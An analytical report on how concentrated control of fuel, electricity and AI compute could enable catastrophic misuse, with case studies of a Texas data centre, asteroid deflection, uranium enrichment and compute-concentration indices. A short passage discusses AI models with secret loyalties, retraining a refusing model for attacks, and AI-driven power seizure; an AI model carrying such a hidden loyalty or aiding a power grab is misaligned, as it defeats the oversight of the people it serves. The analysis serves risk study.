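# Concentrated control over energy, computing and infrastructure as a route to catastrophic misuse

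## What it means to control a critical flow

A critical flow is a continuous supply, such as fuel, electricity, computing power or connectivity, whose interruption or diversion would do serious harm. Power stations need fuel, hospitals and water pumps need electricity, and a growing share of office work, research and government depends on computers in distant data centres. For some of these supplies, a handful of states, firms or even single people can decide who receives how much. Artificial intelligence (AI) makes such control worrying in a new way, because whoever directs the largest AI systems may come to do with machines what once took the cooperation of many people. These systems need vast amounts of electricity and specialised chips in a few places.

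Stargate Abilene, a data centre in Texas where OpenAI runs its AI work, can illustrate most of the vocabulary. *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a profile by the research organisation Epoch AI (updated November 2026), estimates that the campus has a capital cost of $31.2 billion and that its computing equipment has a power of 824 megawatts. Cooling and other overheads bring the whole site's power to about 1.2 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). Epoch AI based these estimates on satellite images, filings and company statements. Oracle, which owns the chips, had confirmed delivery of six of the eight buildings by September. Epoch AI inferred from the pace of construction that the last two were running by November.

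### Flows, stocks and what storage buys

A flow is a rate, such as the number of barrels a pipeline delivers each day, and a stock is an amount, such as the number of barrels in a storage tank. If a stock holds S, its users consume d a day, and r a day still arrives, the stock lasts S / (d − r) days. A country that imports all its oil and stores ninety days' worth would run out after ninety days if all imports stopped, or after 270 days if it lost a third of them.

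A government can use the time its reserves provide to negotiate, ration, or arrange substitution, which means replacing the lost flow with other sources, routes or methods, or learning to do without. But reserves run down, and they can only be refilled through a flow that somebody controls. A supplier who can credibly withhold supply for a year still has leverage over a buyer with three months of reserves.

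The respite is usually much shorter for electricity. At full power, Abilene would need about 29 gigawatt-hours of stored energy to run for a single day on storage. Data centres typically keep diesel generators for emergencies, and the plans for one of Anthropic's sites include 238 of them. But American clean-air rules impose major permitting requirements on any facility that emits more than 100 tons of pollutants a year, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* calculates that gigawatt-scale generators could reach that threshold within a few hours. Under those rules, diesel can only cover temporary gaps in supply.

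An AI chip is a stock that yields a flow of compute, the processing capacity on which AI models train and run. An installed chip keeps supplying compute for as long as it works and has power, even if the maker never sells its owner another. Cutting off new chips therefore takes effect slowly, while cutting off electricity stops the compute at once. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading models grows about fivefold a year. On that trend, a cluster just big enough for the largest training run of one year would supply a twenty-fifth of what the largest run needs two years later, even if its own capacity had not fallen.

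### Control and ownership

Control over a flow is the practical ability to direct, withhold or observe it. Directing means deciding where the flow goes and what it is used for there. Withholding means denying it to somebody, or threatening to. Observing means knowing who uses it, how much, and for what. A state, firm or person with even one of these abilities is a holder.

Observation, which seems the mildest of the three, lets a supplier tell its customers apart, which it must do to cut off just one of them. Observation can also do harm directly, even when nobody loses access to anything. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, gives the hypothetical case of three large AI companies that amass a critical quantity of data and sell it to a government, which uses it for surveillance.

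The owner of a resource often controls it, but a different party can control how it is used. At Abilene, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI decides what they compute. Ownership and use are also divided in the wider Stargate programme. Under the plans Epoch AI describes, either Oracle or the investment company SoftBank will own the hardware at each of the seven American sites, and all seven will serve OpenAI.

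Ownership and control are not completely separate, since a firm that owns the chips and runs the cloud service on them can presumably shut a tenant out and argue about the contract afterwards. Government offers a clearer case of control without ownership. On 3 August 2026 the governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, ordered a pause on all new data-centre connections to the state's main grid, without needing to own any of the projects he held up. Patel (2026) reported in *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* that analysts at BNEF had warned the accompanying audit could cost projects up to $15 billion.

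Control over a flow is also narrower than power. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs follow the sociologist Max Weber in defining power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. A firm with complete control of a pipeline may have little power in this sense if its customers can quickly switch to another supplier. Control is more likely to bring power at a chokepoint, which is a place, firm or process that most of a flow must pass through and that is hard to bypass.

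### Withholding and own use

Whoever controls a critical flow can do harm in two ways. They can withhold it from others, as when a gas supplier closes a valve in winter to force a concession. They can also use it themselves, as when a ruler uses a national data centre to run software that tracks opponents.

Withholding a flow works to the extent that the victims rely on it, and it weakens as they find substitutes. The holder's own use of the flow can harm people who don't depend on it and may never have bought any. But the flow must be able to do damage on a large scale, which depends on how easily a productive capacity converts to destructive ends. Stead and Hobbs describe both routes, under other names, for AI. In one, an actor that controls indispensable infrastructure dictates terms to the governments and industries that depend on it. In the other, an actor with privileged access to AI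 systems inside the administration and the police overwhelms the institutions meant to restrain it. A holder of compute can also combine the two by using the compute it denies to customers for its own projects.

### Misuse, accident, sabotage and rogue AI

Deliberate misuse by the rightful holder occurs when someone whose control rests on law, contract or office uses it to do harm, while all the equipment works as it should. Most causes of power cuts and fuel shortages, such as storms that bring down transmission lines, have nothing to do with anyone's ambitions. Sabotage is deliberate, but a saboteur who blows up a pipeline cannot turn the flow back on, and so has little to bargain with beyond the threat of another explosion.

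*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts AI risks by who or what bears the main responsibility. Misuse is people using AI to do harm. Misalignment is an AI system pursuing goals its makers did not intend. Systemic risks emerge from the way AI fits into society, without any single actor intending them, and the paper includes the concentration of power among these. That category suits a gradual shift of wealth towards the owners of chips, but it fits much less well when a minister decides to black out a rebellious province. Concentrated control over flows is better understood as a condition that can allow one person's misuse to cause harm on a very large scale.

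Some cases fall between categories. An intruder who hacks into a control system and stays there becomes a holder in practice, though not a rightful one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a cyber-attack on an automated military could disable its weapons or give the attacker control of them. An AI model with a secret loyalty, trained to serve one person while appearing to serve everybody, would look from outside like an AI that had gone wrong, but a person would have chosen its behaviour. *Extreme power concentration*, Rose Hadshar's profile for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, concedes that there is no clear line between people concentrating power and AI systems doing so, and that many scenarios would involve some of both.

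The distinctions still matter because the remedies differ. A second pipeline protects a city against storms and saboteurs, but not against whoever controls both.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Here, a catastrophe means harm on the scale of millions of deaths, or a lasting loss of a society's ability to govern itself. The second part includes a seizure of power that kills few people but ends in lock-in, a situation nobody can reverse, such as the rule of one group. Grey and Segerie instead call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly 10% of the world's population, some 800 million people, across a wide area, and recovery remains possible. They put a permanent totalitarian regime in a separate "existential" category. A fuel blockade that starved five million people in one country would probably not meet their threshold for a catastrophe. That threshold seems too high for this subject,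 because much of the harm could be confined to one country.

Most published definitions of extreme power concentration are more demanding still. Stead and Hobbs set three conditions: AI enables one actor or a small group to acquire power, that actor uses it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result becomes so entrenched that it "cannot be meaningfully contested or reversed". The grant-maker Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* describes a small group gaining "durable control over the lives of everyone else". 80,000 Hours describes an end state in which a few people make all the important decisions about the future, and even seizing the most powerful government in the world would not by itself qualify. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes the extreme as a single country, company or person holding almost all global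 power. By contrast, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* uses a much broader category that includes an unfair distribution of AI's benefits and rising inequality.

All of them require AI to be the cause. Neither the fuel blockade nor a dictator's permanent capture of one mid-sized state would satisfy any of them, although both would be catastrophes. Holding most of the world's AI chips would, alone, meet at most the first of Stead and Hobbs's three conditions.

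Ordinary market power falls further short. A firm with market power can charge more than competition would allow, but competitors, regulators and customers can usually limit the loss and later undo it. The largest firms are also small relative to the world economy. 80,000 Hours puts Walmart's revenue at $680 billion, about 0.6% of world output, and even that overstates the firm's size, because revenue includes the cost of everything Walmart buys in. Size is an imperfect guide, since a small firm can control a chokepoint. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a better test. It argues that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe, and that anyone who claims concentration could lead to catastrophe has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

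### One gigawatt, link by link

Abilene depends on a chain that runs from gas wells to the people who instruct its models. At each link, someone could stop the flow and someone could redirect it, though these are often different people.

**Fuel.** Crusoe, which developed and operates the Stargate site in Abilene, finished installing 360 megawatts of gas turbines there in January 2026, according to Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene*. A gas supplier or pipeline company could stop the turbines, but they cover less than a third of the site's full demand, and the grid can supply the rest. A campus that relies on gas alone is more exposed. In July 2026, ServerNews' *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные* cited a SemiAnalysis finding that trouble getting gas to the fuel cells of Project Jupiter, a 2.45-gigawatt campus that Oracle plans to lease, could delay it by a year or two. A deliberate refusal to deliver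 gas could have a similar effect to this supply problem. A gas company can also redirect its gas to another buyer, but it cannot change what the chips compute.

On-site plants also need permits. Texas stopped issuing them for data centres for two months in the autumn of 2026. When it resumed in November, one permit allowed 620 gas engines for another OpenAI campus (Thomas, 2026, *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's … Gas Power Plant*). The campus's earlier permit had covered less than half of what it needs. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect, had said during her campaign that she would pause all data-centre permits until there were new guardrails.

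**Grid connection.** The rest of Abilene's electricity comes through the grid that the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages. Utility Dive reported that a state law, Senate Bill 6, requires large non-critical users to accept cuts when the grid has to shed customers in an emergency. Butler Snow's *Texas Legislature Adopts New Law Regarding Large Load Interconnection and Operation* explains that this requirement covers users who connected after 31 December 2025, so any part of Abilene that connected earlier would be exempt. The rule does not entitle officials to cut off a data centre because they object to its work.

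Nvidia supplies Abilene's chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the world's advanced semiconductors. Either firm, or a government with authority over it, could delay the next shipment or send it to another buyer. They have little control over chips already installed.

Two companies operate the Abilene site. Crusoe runs the buildings, and Oracle leases them and operates the cloud service inside. Oracle is a hyperscaler, one of the few companies that own the largest fleets of data centres. Either company could shut the site down or give its capacity to somebody else. Something close to that second case has happened next door. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI dropped a plan to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts, and Microsoft then partnered with Crusoe on the adjacent 900-megawatt site. But OpenAI gave up that future capacity by choice, while evicting a tenant from running machines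 would mean breaking a contract.

OpenAI's leaders, and the staff with the necessary access, decide what the chips train and whose instructions the models follow. They could redirect the computing power without a new turbine, cable or building, because the racks that answer customers' questions could also be used to plan a cyber-attack. OpenAI's board, a court or employees who refuse to take part could stop such a project, as could any of the firms and officials further up the chain.

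Those firms and officials would first have to know about the attack. Satellite images show the cooling equipment around a data centre, but Epoch AI notes that outsiders often cannot be sure who is using the compute inside. A gas supplier or grid operator can measure how much energy the site uses, but the amount would be much the same whether the chips were being used to answer customers or to plan the attack.

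## How the same capacity serves productive and destructive ends

Something is dual-use if it can serve both productive and destructive purposes. A data centre that draws the same power for an attack as for ordinary work is an extreme case. Nearly every critical flow is dual-use to some degree, but turning one to harm may take decades of spaceflight or only a typed sentence, and that difference largely determines how long everyone else has to react.

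### Three kinds of dual use

Some energy can cause destruction directly if somebody releases it in the wrong place or steers it the wrong way. The water behind a hydroelectric dam powers a city's lights by turning turbines, but it can flood part of the same city if it is released all at once. An opinion article on Common Dreams, a progressive news site, compares a gigawatt sent through power lines, which supplies a small or medium-sized city, with a gigawatt of heat in a firestorm, which can burn that city down within hours.

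Adjustable equipment can cause harm indirectly, because its operators can set it up to make either a safe or a dangerous product. A uranium enrichment plant, for example, can supply power stations or a weapons programme.

General inputs, such as electricity and compute, enable almost any activity. The same article observes that nearly everything people use "represents a little fire somewhere", because someone burned fuel to mine, smelt, ship or heat it. These inputs need no conversion to serve a destructive end, though the machines they power may.

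| | Work needed to convert it to harm | Time | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered energy (an asteroid) | Space missions and repeated, precisely measured pushes | Years to decades | High for the orbit, lower for the pushes |
| Adjustable equipment (uranium enrichment) | Rearranging a plant and running it for longer | Days to begin, longer to finish | High to inspectors inside, low from outside |
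| General input (compute) | New instructions, or a different model file | Minutes | Very low from outside |

### Steering an asteroid

The energy of a moving body is E = ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed. A spherical rock 140 metres across has a volume of about 1.4 million cubic metres. At two tonnes per cubic metre, a plausible density for a stony asteroid, its mass is about 2.9 billion kilograms. At 20 kilometres a second, a typical speed for an impact with Earth, it carries about 5.8 × 10¹⁷ joules, or roughly 140 megatons of TNT, compared with about 50 megatons for the most powerful nuclear weapon ever tested.

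Changing the rock's course takes far less energy than its impact would release. If the rock is due to hit the centre of the Earth's disc in ten years, making it miss means shifting its arrival point by about one Earth radius, or 6,400 kilometres. That requires changing its velocity by about two centimetres a second, a millionth of its speed, though the real figure depends on the orbit and can be several times smaller. Because energy rises with the square of velocity, this change takes at least about a million-millionth of the energy the impact would release. A spacecraft has to use much more than this minimum to deliver the push, but still only a tiny fraction of the impact energy.

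NASA has already delivered a smaller push. In 2022 its DART spacecraft struck a 160-metre asteroid and changed its velocity by a little under three millimetres a second. Physics World's *Asteroid deflection* describes DART as the first steps towards a planetary defence system.

In *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, the astronomers Sagan and Ostro (1994) pointed out that any method that can push an asteroid off a collision course can also push a harmless one onto it. They and two colleagues calculated, for example, that nuclear explosives totalling only about 60 megatons could send the asteroid 1991 OA into the Earth in 2070. By the formula above, a rock one kilometre wide carries about 50,000 megatons, so explosives on that scale could redirect an object carrying about 800 times their own energy. Sagan and Ostro estimated that an asteroid roughly 1.5 kilometres wide would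 be large enough to cause a global catastrophe, probably killing more than a billion people.

Sagan and Ostro compared two risks. Natural impacts that disrupt civilisation come every few hundred thousand years, which puts the chance of one in the next century at one in a few thousand. Nobody knows the chance that a government or a fanatic would misuse technology for deflecting asteroids, but Sagan and Ostro thought it was probably much higher. They did not think deterrence could be relied on, because Hitler had ordered the destruction of Germany in 1945. They recommended a telescope survey to find the dangerous objects, and no deflection system until the survey found one on course to hit Earth. Since astronomers would probably have decades of warning, waiting would add almost no risk. Comets from the outer solar system are an exception, with only a few months' warning, but they considered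 a defence against those unaffordable anyway.

Sagan and Ostro accepted that few asteroids could be used in this way. Of the roughly 100 kilometre-sized objects then known to cross the Earth's orbit, only about one a century would pass close enough to divert. But they estimated that some 2,000 such objects existed, which would mean one every five years at the same rate. A survey that finds these objects to protect the Earth would therefore also give an attacker a list of candidates.

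Sagan and Ostro also wrote that aiming an asteroid at the Earth, though harder than deflecting one, would not be harder by orders of magnitude. That seems too strong as a general rule. An asteroid due to pass at the distance of the Moon has to move about sixty Earth radii to hit the Earth. If it is pushed ten years ahead, its speed has to change by about 1.2 metres a second, compared with two centimetres a second for deflecting an asteroid that would otherwise hit. Sagan and Ostro themselves say that a single push of more than about one metre a second would break the body apart, and *No nuclear option* notes that nobody can predict the paths of the fragments. An attacker would need either a long series of smaller pushes or an asteroid that was already going to pass very close to the Earth. Such asteroids are rare, and the claim holds only for them.

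*Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons*, a paper from the philanthropic adviser Founders Pledge, traces the idea to the aerospace writer Dandridge Cole in the early 1960s and argues that Sagan overstated the danger. As a weapon, a large asteroid is indiscriminate, works only once, and arrives so late that the dispute behind the attack may be over. Aiming an asteroid at the Earth is also harder than deflecting one, because a defender only has to make it miss. A state or doomsday cult with the resources to move asteroids could build nuclear or biological weapons more cheaply.

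The argument that suitable asteroids are scarce is weaker for smaller ones. Founders Pledge quotes a study by the research organisation RAND, *Space Weapons, Earth Wars*, which found that an attacker willing to wait a month or two could routinely find asteroids with the effect of nuclear weapons, from tens of kilotons to many megatons. Once the attacker decided to use one, it would still take months to arrive. *Space Weapons, Earth Wars* suggests that asteroids might be of "only academic interest" to a state that already has nuclear missiles, which arrive in under an hour. That is persuasive for states with ordinary military aims, but less so for the rare ruler who wants destruction for its own sake.

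Telescopes in many countries would follow an object like 1991 OA, and its new orbit would be hard to hide for long. Sagan and Ostro were less sure that anyone would detect the nuclear explosions used to push it. Somebody would have to watch for explosions as far as 300 million kilometres away, and an attacker might set them off behind the asteroid. Sagan and Ostro also doubted that every country would share its tracking data.

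Detecting the diversion only helps if somebody can reverse it. Founders Pledge assumes that a world with asteroid weapons would also have the means to push an asteroid away again. But the less time remains, the larger the push must be. On the simple estimate above, a rock aimed at the centre of the Earth's disc needs a push of two centimetres a second with ten years left, twenty with one year left, and more than a metre a second in the last ten weeks. A defender therefore needs the spacecraft ready, or enough warning to build them. If one state held all of that technology, its victims could watch the asteroid approach for years without being able to deflect it. Sagan and Ostro called the idea of many nations holding the technology and checking one another "wildly unrealistic".

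The political scientist Daniel Deudney extends the argument to space expansion as a whole in *Dark Skies* (2020). As Founders Pledge summarises it, he considers bombardment with asteroids "more plausible after successful colonization than among Earth-bound states". Mining companies would move asteroids routinely, so the equipment and skill would be common. A settlement on Mars would be closer to the asteroid belt, and Earth's deeper gravity well makes it easier to hit than to attack from. Most importantly, attackers on Earth are restrained by having to survive the darkened skies and failed harvests themselves, but settlers on another planet would not be.

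Founders Pledge replies that settlers might stay loyal to groups on Earth or want the planet's resources intact, and that a civilisation with that much energy would have faster weapons, such as directed beams. With the last point, it concedes much of Deudney's case, since those weapons would also steer enormous energy. But his argument depends on large, independent settlements, and none exists yet.

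Some published figures also need care. In a table based on Deudney's, Founders Pledge gives asteroids of 100 to 300 metres an energy of 4 million megatons. A single 300-metre rock would have to travel at about 1,000 kilometres a second to carry that much energy, roughly fifty times the typical impact speed. At 20 kilometres a second it would carry about 1,300 megatons, enough for a regional disaster but not the end of civilisation.

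### Enriching uranium

The same machines that enrich uranium for reactor fuel can also enrich it for bombs. Natural uranium consists mainly of two isotopes, which are atoms of the same element with different masses. About 0.7% of it is uranium-235, which readily sustains a chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5% uranium-235, while weapons designers generally want about 90%.

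A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the slightly heavier uranium-238 drifts outwards, leaving the gas near the centre a little richer in uranium-235. One machine enriches the gas very little, so engineers connect many in a cascade, each passing its richer gas to the next. Separative work measures the effort of dividing a batch of uranium into an enriched part and a depleted part. It depends on the amounts of material and the uranium-235 concentrations at the start and end, not on the type of machine. Operators state a plant's capacity in separative work units per year. Whoever controls the plant can use that capacity for reactor fuel or for other purposes, including weapons.

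Enriching uranium to 4% uranium-235 for reactor fuel removes most of the atoms that must be removed to reach 90%. A thousand atoms of natural uranium include about seven of uranium-235. To reach 4%, a plant must remove 825 of the others, leaving the seven among 175 atoms. To reach 90%, it must remove only another 167 or so, leaving about eight atoms in total.

This count leaves out the uranium-235 that a real plant loses in its waste, and separative work isn't simply proportional to the number of atoms removed. A common published estimate is that about 70% of the work needed to make weapons-grade uranium is done by the time it reaches reactor grade. A country with a large stock of reactor fuel and a working plant has therefore completed most of the enrichment for a weapon while doing only what a peaceful programme would do. It would still need other skills and facilities to turn the material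 into a working weapon.

The purpose of a uranium enrichment plant can change quickly. Under a 2015 agreement with six world powers, Iran limited its enrichment to 3.67%. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran later began exceeding the limit. In April 2021 Iran announced that it would enrich to 60%, and within a week the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, confirmed that it had started.

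The world learned of that change quickly because Iran announced it and inspectors could take measurements inside the plant. From outside, a centrifuge hall looks much the same whatever it makes, and it uses little electricity for an industrial site. A 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy responded to the same difficulty. Inspectors do have a great advantage, because the product is a physical material that they can sample to learn how far it has been enriched.

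### From a gigawatt to copies of a model

Misuse of compute may leave no suspicious material to sample. It is also hard to picture how much compute a holder can redirect when it is measured in gigawatts, so it helps to convert the power into a number of chips, and the chips into a number of AI model copies working at the same time.

ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* calculates that a 400-megawatt data centre could hold at most 2,154 racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips, after allowing for cooling, networking and other equipment. At 72 chips per rack, that is about 390,000 chips per gigawatt. A different method gives a similar answer. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a data centre typically draws about twice the rated power of its AI chips. The newer GB300 is rated at about 1.4 kilowatts, so each chip needs about 2.8 kilowatts of site power, and a gigawatt supports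 roughly 360,000.

Actual chip fleets look consistent with this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 provided as much computing power as about 1.7 million H100s, an older Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power. That is about 900,000 H100-equivalents per gigawatt, and each newer chip counts as more than two.

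An AI model is a very large file of numbers that chips load into memory and use to compute responses. One loaded file can serve many sessions at once. An agent is a session in which the model works through a task step by step with tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test of how many agents a set of chips can run at once. The testers replay recorded sessions of agents fixing problems in public software, adding agents until the responses become too slow. NVIDIA reports 57.5 agents per GB300 chip for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient Chinese model that anyone can download. At that rate, the 360,000 chips that a gigawatt can power could run about 21 million agents at once.

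NVIDIA also reports 61,400 agents per megawatt, which would suggest 61 million per gigawatt. That is about three times too high for a real site because, as Artificial Analysis explains, the figure includes only the power used by the AI chips and their memory, not by the other processors, networking and cooling.

The most capable models need more compute per copy. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that all the AI hardware produced from 2025 to 2027 could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the leading models, Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives a range of 33 to 171 million agents on the same hardware, or 2% to 9% as many. At those shares, one gigawatt could run roughly 360,000 to 1.9 million copies of a leading model at once. Running day and night, they would work as many hours as 1.5 to 8 million full-time employees.

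These figures count hours of work and don't measure its quality. They also apply only if the holder uses every chip to run agents, whereas OpenAI devoted about half of its compute to research and training in 2025. Other methods give very different totals. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, an estimate from October 2025, compared the text that OpenAI's models produced with the pace of human thought and work. It arrived at 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Such estimates also go out of date quickly. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power could support nearly 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. A holder can therefore run more agents on the same gigawatt just by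 updating the software.

None of these copies is limited to one kind of work. The chips multiply and add numbers whether the model is comparing drug candidates or looking for a way into a hospital's network. Only the instructions and the data that the agents can reach differ, so a holder can redirect a fleet without new equipment. If the model refuses, a holder who has its file can retrain it or load another model on the same machines, though this takes longer.

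Companies routinely reassign computing capacity. Google divides its capacity between its own AI laboratory, products such as search, and outside customers, and SpaceX rents some of its capacity to its competitors Anthropic and Google. Because a sudden change in what a data centre does is normal, it is a poor warning sign of misuse.

Even someone who could read the instructions given to an agent might struggle to tell whether their purpose is harmful. An agent that searches a program for security flaws does much the same work for a defender who wants to repair them as for an intruder, so the purpose may become clear only when somebody uses the result.

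### If almost everything is dual-use

Knives, lorries, fertiliser and steel can all be used for violence, and a category that includes them may seem too broad to guide anybody. Founders Pledge raises a version of this objection about future weapons. It prefers to fund arms control in general over measures against any particular weapon, because so many weapons are possible.

Being easy to turn into a weapon is not enough to make something a special case. A cook can turn a kitchen knife into a weapon in a second, without warning, but one knife injures few people, and a million knives are dangerous on a large scale only if a million people agree to use them that way. A large steelmaker, by contrast, could supply an army, but turning its steel into tanks takes factories, months and thousands of workers, and other countries can usually see it happening.

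A critical flow becomes a special case when one decision can redirect a very large amount of it and cause harm before others can notice and respond. Electricity alone seldom meets this condition, because it has to power a machine, and most machines do only a few things. A gigawatt supplied to an aluminium smelter can make aluminium, while the same gigawatt supplied to a data centre runs computers that have almost as many uses as electricity itself and can also do much of the labour. This labour is why some people worry that AI could be used to seize power.

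How much an attacker can do with computing power alone depends on the kind of attack. A cyberattack can take place entirely on computers, within hours. A biological weapon also needs materials and laboratory work, which take time and give other people a chance to notice, however many copies of a model help with the planning.

A flow also has to keep running, unlike a stockpile of bombs or an asteroid that is already on course. A million agents, for example, stop working when they lose electricity.

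## How to measure concentration of control

An electricity supplier has less power over a data centre that can buy elsewhere. In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman studied this kind of dependence between countries and asked how a government could use trade to dominate its neighbours. Imports can strengthen a country directly, for example by supplying its army. Trade also gives the country influence over partners that cannot easily do without it, because the country can threaten to stop trading.

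Hirschman's main example was Nazi Germany's trade with south-eastern Europe. In 1938 Germany bought more than half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria accounted for only one or two per cent of Germany's trade. Either government could have ended the trade, but only Bulgaria would have suffered badly. To see how common Bulgaria's position was, Hirschman measured how far a country's trade depended on a few partners. He squared each partner's percentage share, added the squares and took the square root.

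### The sum of squared shares

Economists now usually leave out the square root. If n holders have shares s₁ to sₙ, in per cent, the index is:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index equals 10,000 when one holder has everything, and approaches zero when many holders each have a tiny share. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal holders that would produce the same result, so 2,500 points is equivalent to four. The American merger guidelines of 2023 treat a market above 1,800 points as highly concentrated. The guidelines are meant to protect customers from high prices, so this threshold has no special meaning for catastrophic misuse.

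Squaring gives large shares more weight. Suppose five firms together own 71% of something. If each has 14.2%, they contribute about 1,000 points to the index. If one has 67% and the other four have 1% each, they contribute about 4,500. When two holders merge or begin to act as one, the index rises by twice the product of their shares, because (a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab.

The measure is usually called the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, though its origin was disputed. Orris Herfindahl used the version without the square root in his 1950 doctoral thesis on the American steel industry, and acknowledged Hirschman's earlier work in a footnote. Many later writers named the index after Herfindahl alone, and others after the Italian statistician Corrado Gini. In 1964 Hirschman protested in a short note, *The Paternity of an Index*, that Gini had not invented it and Herfindahl had only reinvented it. He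 was right about Herfindahl, but his claim about Gini is weaker, because in 1912 Gini published a measure of variety that equals one minus the same sum of squares, with the shares written as fractions. Hirschman's own contribution was to apply the calculation to economic power.

### Five firms or one country

Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together owned 63% of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025, the latest date for which ownership shares are available. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) gives Epoch AI's figures for each firm, in H100-equivalents: about 5 million for Google, just under 3.5 million for Microsoft, 2.5 million for Amazon, 2.25 million for Meta and just over 1 million for Oracle. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world total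 at about 20 million.

The five shares are therefore about 25%, 17%, 12.5%, 11% and 5%, and their squares add up to roughly 1,200 points. No other single owner seems to be larger than Oracle, and even if firms of Oracle's size held all of the other 29%, they would add only about 140 points. Counted by firm, AI compute is about as concentrated as a market with seven or eight equal competitors, which is below the guidelines' threshold.

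But all five firms are subject to American law. If they are counted as one firm, their combined 71% share contributes 71², or 5,041, points. About 3,800 of those points come from assuming that the five act together.

Whether that assumption is right depends on what the government wants the firms to do. The American government can use sanctions to forbid all five to serve a particular foreign customer, so a foreign government worried about losing access should count them as one. Ordering all five to run the government's own software would be much harder, since the firms could go to court and their engineers would have to cooperate. For that kind of misuse, counting the firms separately is more accurate.

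Even the count by country is incomplete. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese customers at just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or compute they rent abroad. The remaining quarter belongs to many owners, some American, such as SpaceX and the cloud company CoreWeave. If every owner outside China were American, the index would be about 9,050. The actual index is lower, because Epoch AI attributes around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025 to projects backed by governments outside the United States.

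Chips can also be counted by location. A data centre that an American firm builds abroad is subject to two governments, and the host government can cut its power or seize it. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, found only three Chinese sites among the 60 largest. The underlying data covers more than 60 large sites, some still under construction, but these represent only about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute. Nobody seems to have published a reliable index by location for the rest.

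These figures are all uncertain, and squaring magnifies the differences. An Epoch AI newsletter used the same ownership dataset but put the five firms' share at "about two-thirds", which would give about 4,500 points instead of 5,041. The estimates also include some chips that had been sold but not yet installed.

These figures may also be out of date. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* puts the growth of world capacity at about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, about 70% of the compute in existence at the end of 2026 will be less than a year old. If the five firms bought 60% of the new capacity, their share would fall to about 63%. If they bought 80%, it would rise to about 77%. Counted as a single firm, they would then contribute between 4,000 and 6,000 points.

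Recent spending doesn't suggest a sharp fall. Chen's *Chart* (2026), from the technology news site DIGITIMES, reports that capital spending by the five largest cloud operators rose 87% in a year, to $181.5 billion for the quarter ending in June, an annual rate of $726 billion. Epoch AI expected global spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year during 2026. The comparison is rough because the operators' total includes things unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

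### Owners and users

The companies that own the most compute often don't decide how it is used. Cloud companies own virtually all the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Google uses around half of its AI compute for its cloud business and some of the rest to select advertisements.

In September 2026, Epoch AI published estimates of how much compute the leading AI developers were using at the end of 2025:

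| Developer | Compute in use (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3–2.2 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0–2.5 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8–1.7 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6–1.6 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | 0.55–0.7 million |

OpenAI may have used more compute than the AI laboratory of the world's largest owner of compute. The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Their share of the compute running worldwide depends on how long new chips take to install. If installation takes three months, about 16 million H100-equivalents were running, and the five used about 38% of them. If it takes six months, about 12 million were running, and the share is about half. In May, Epoch AI had concluded that the share was probably less than half.

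Under the three-month assumption, the five developers contribute about 330 points to an index of users, compared with about 1,200 for the five largest owners. The full index of users is unknown. Much of the remaining compute probably runs recommendation systems, freely downloadable models and scientific software.

The owner of compute is usually better placed to withhold it, while the user is better placed to direct it to a project of its own. Some arrangements make it harder to separate the two roles. For example, Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on Microsoft's machines and sells access to them. Epoch AI estimates that this compute may be up to a quarter as large as OpenAI's own fleet. OpenAI may not be able to switch those machines to research, even though they run its models.

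A customer can also depend heavily on one supplier even when the market as a whole looks competitive. Hirschman's measure can show this if it is calculated for one customer's suppliers, much as he calculated it for each country's trading partners. Amazon's Trainium2 chips made up an estimated 52% of Anthropic's computing power at the end of 2025, measured in electricity (range 35% to 70%). At 52%, Amazon alone contributes about 2,700 points to an index of Anthropic's suppliers.

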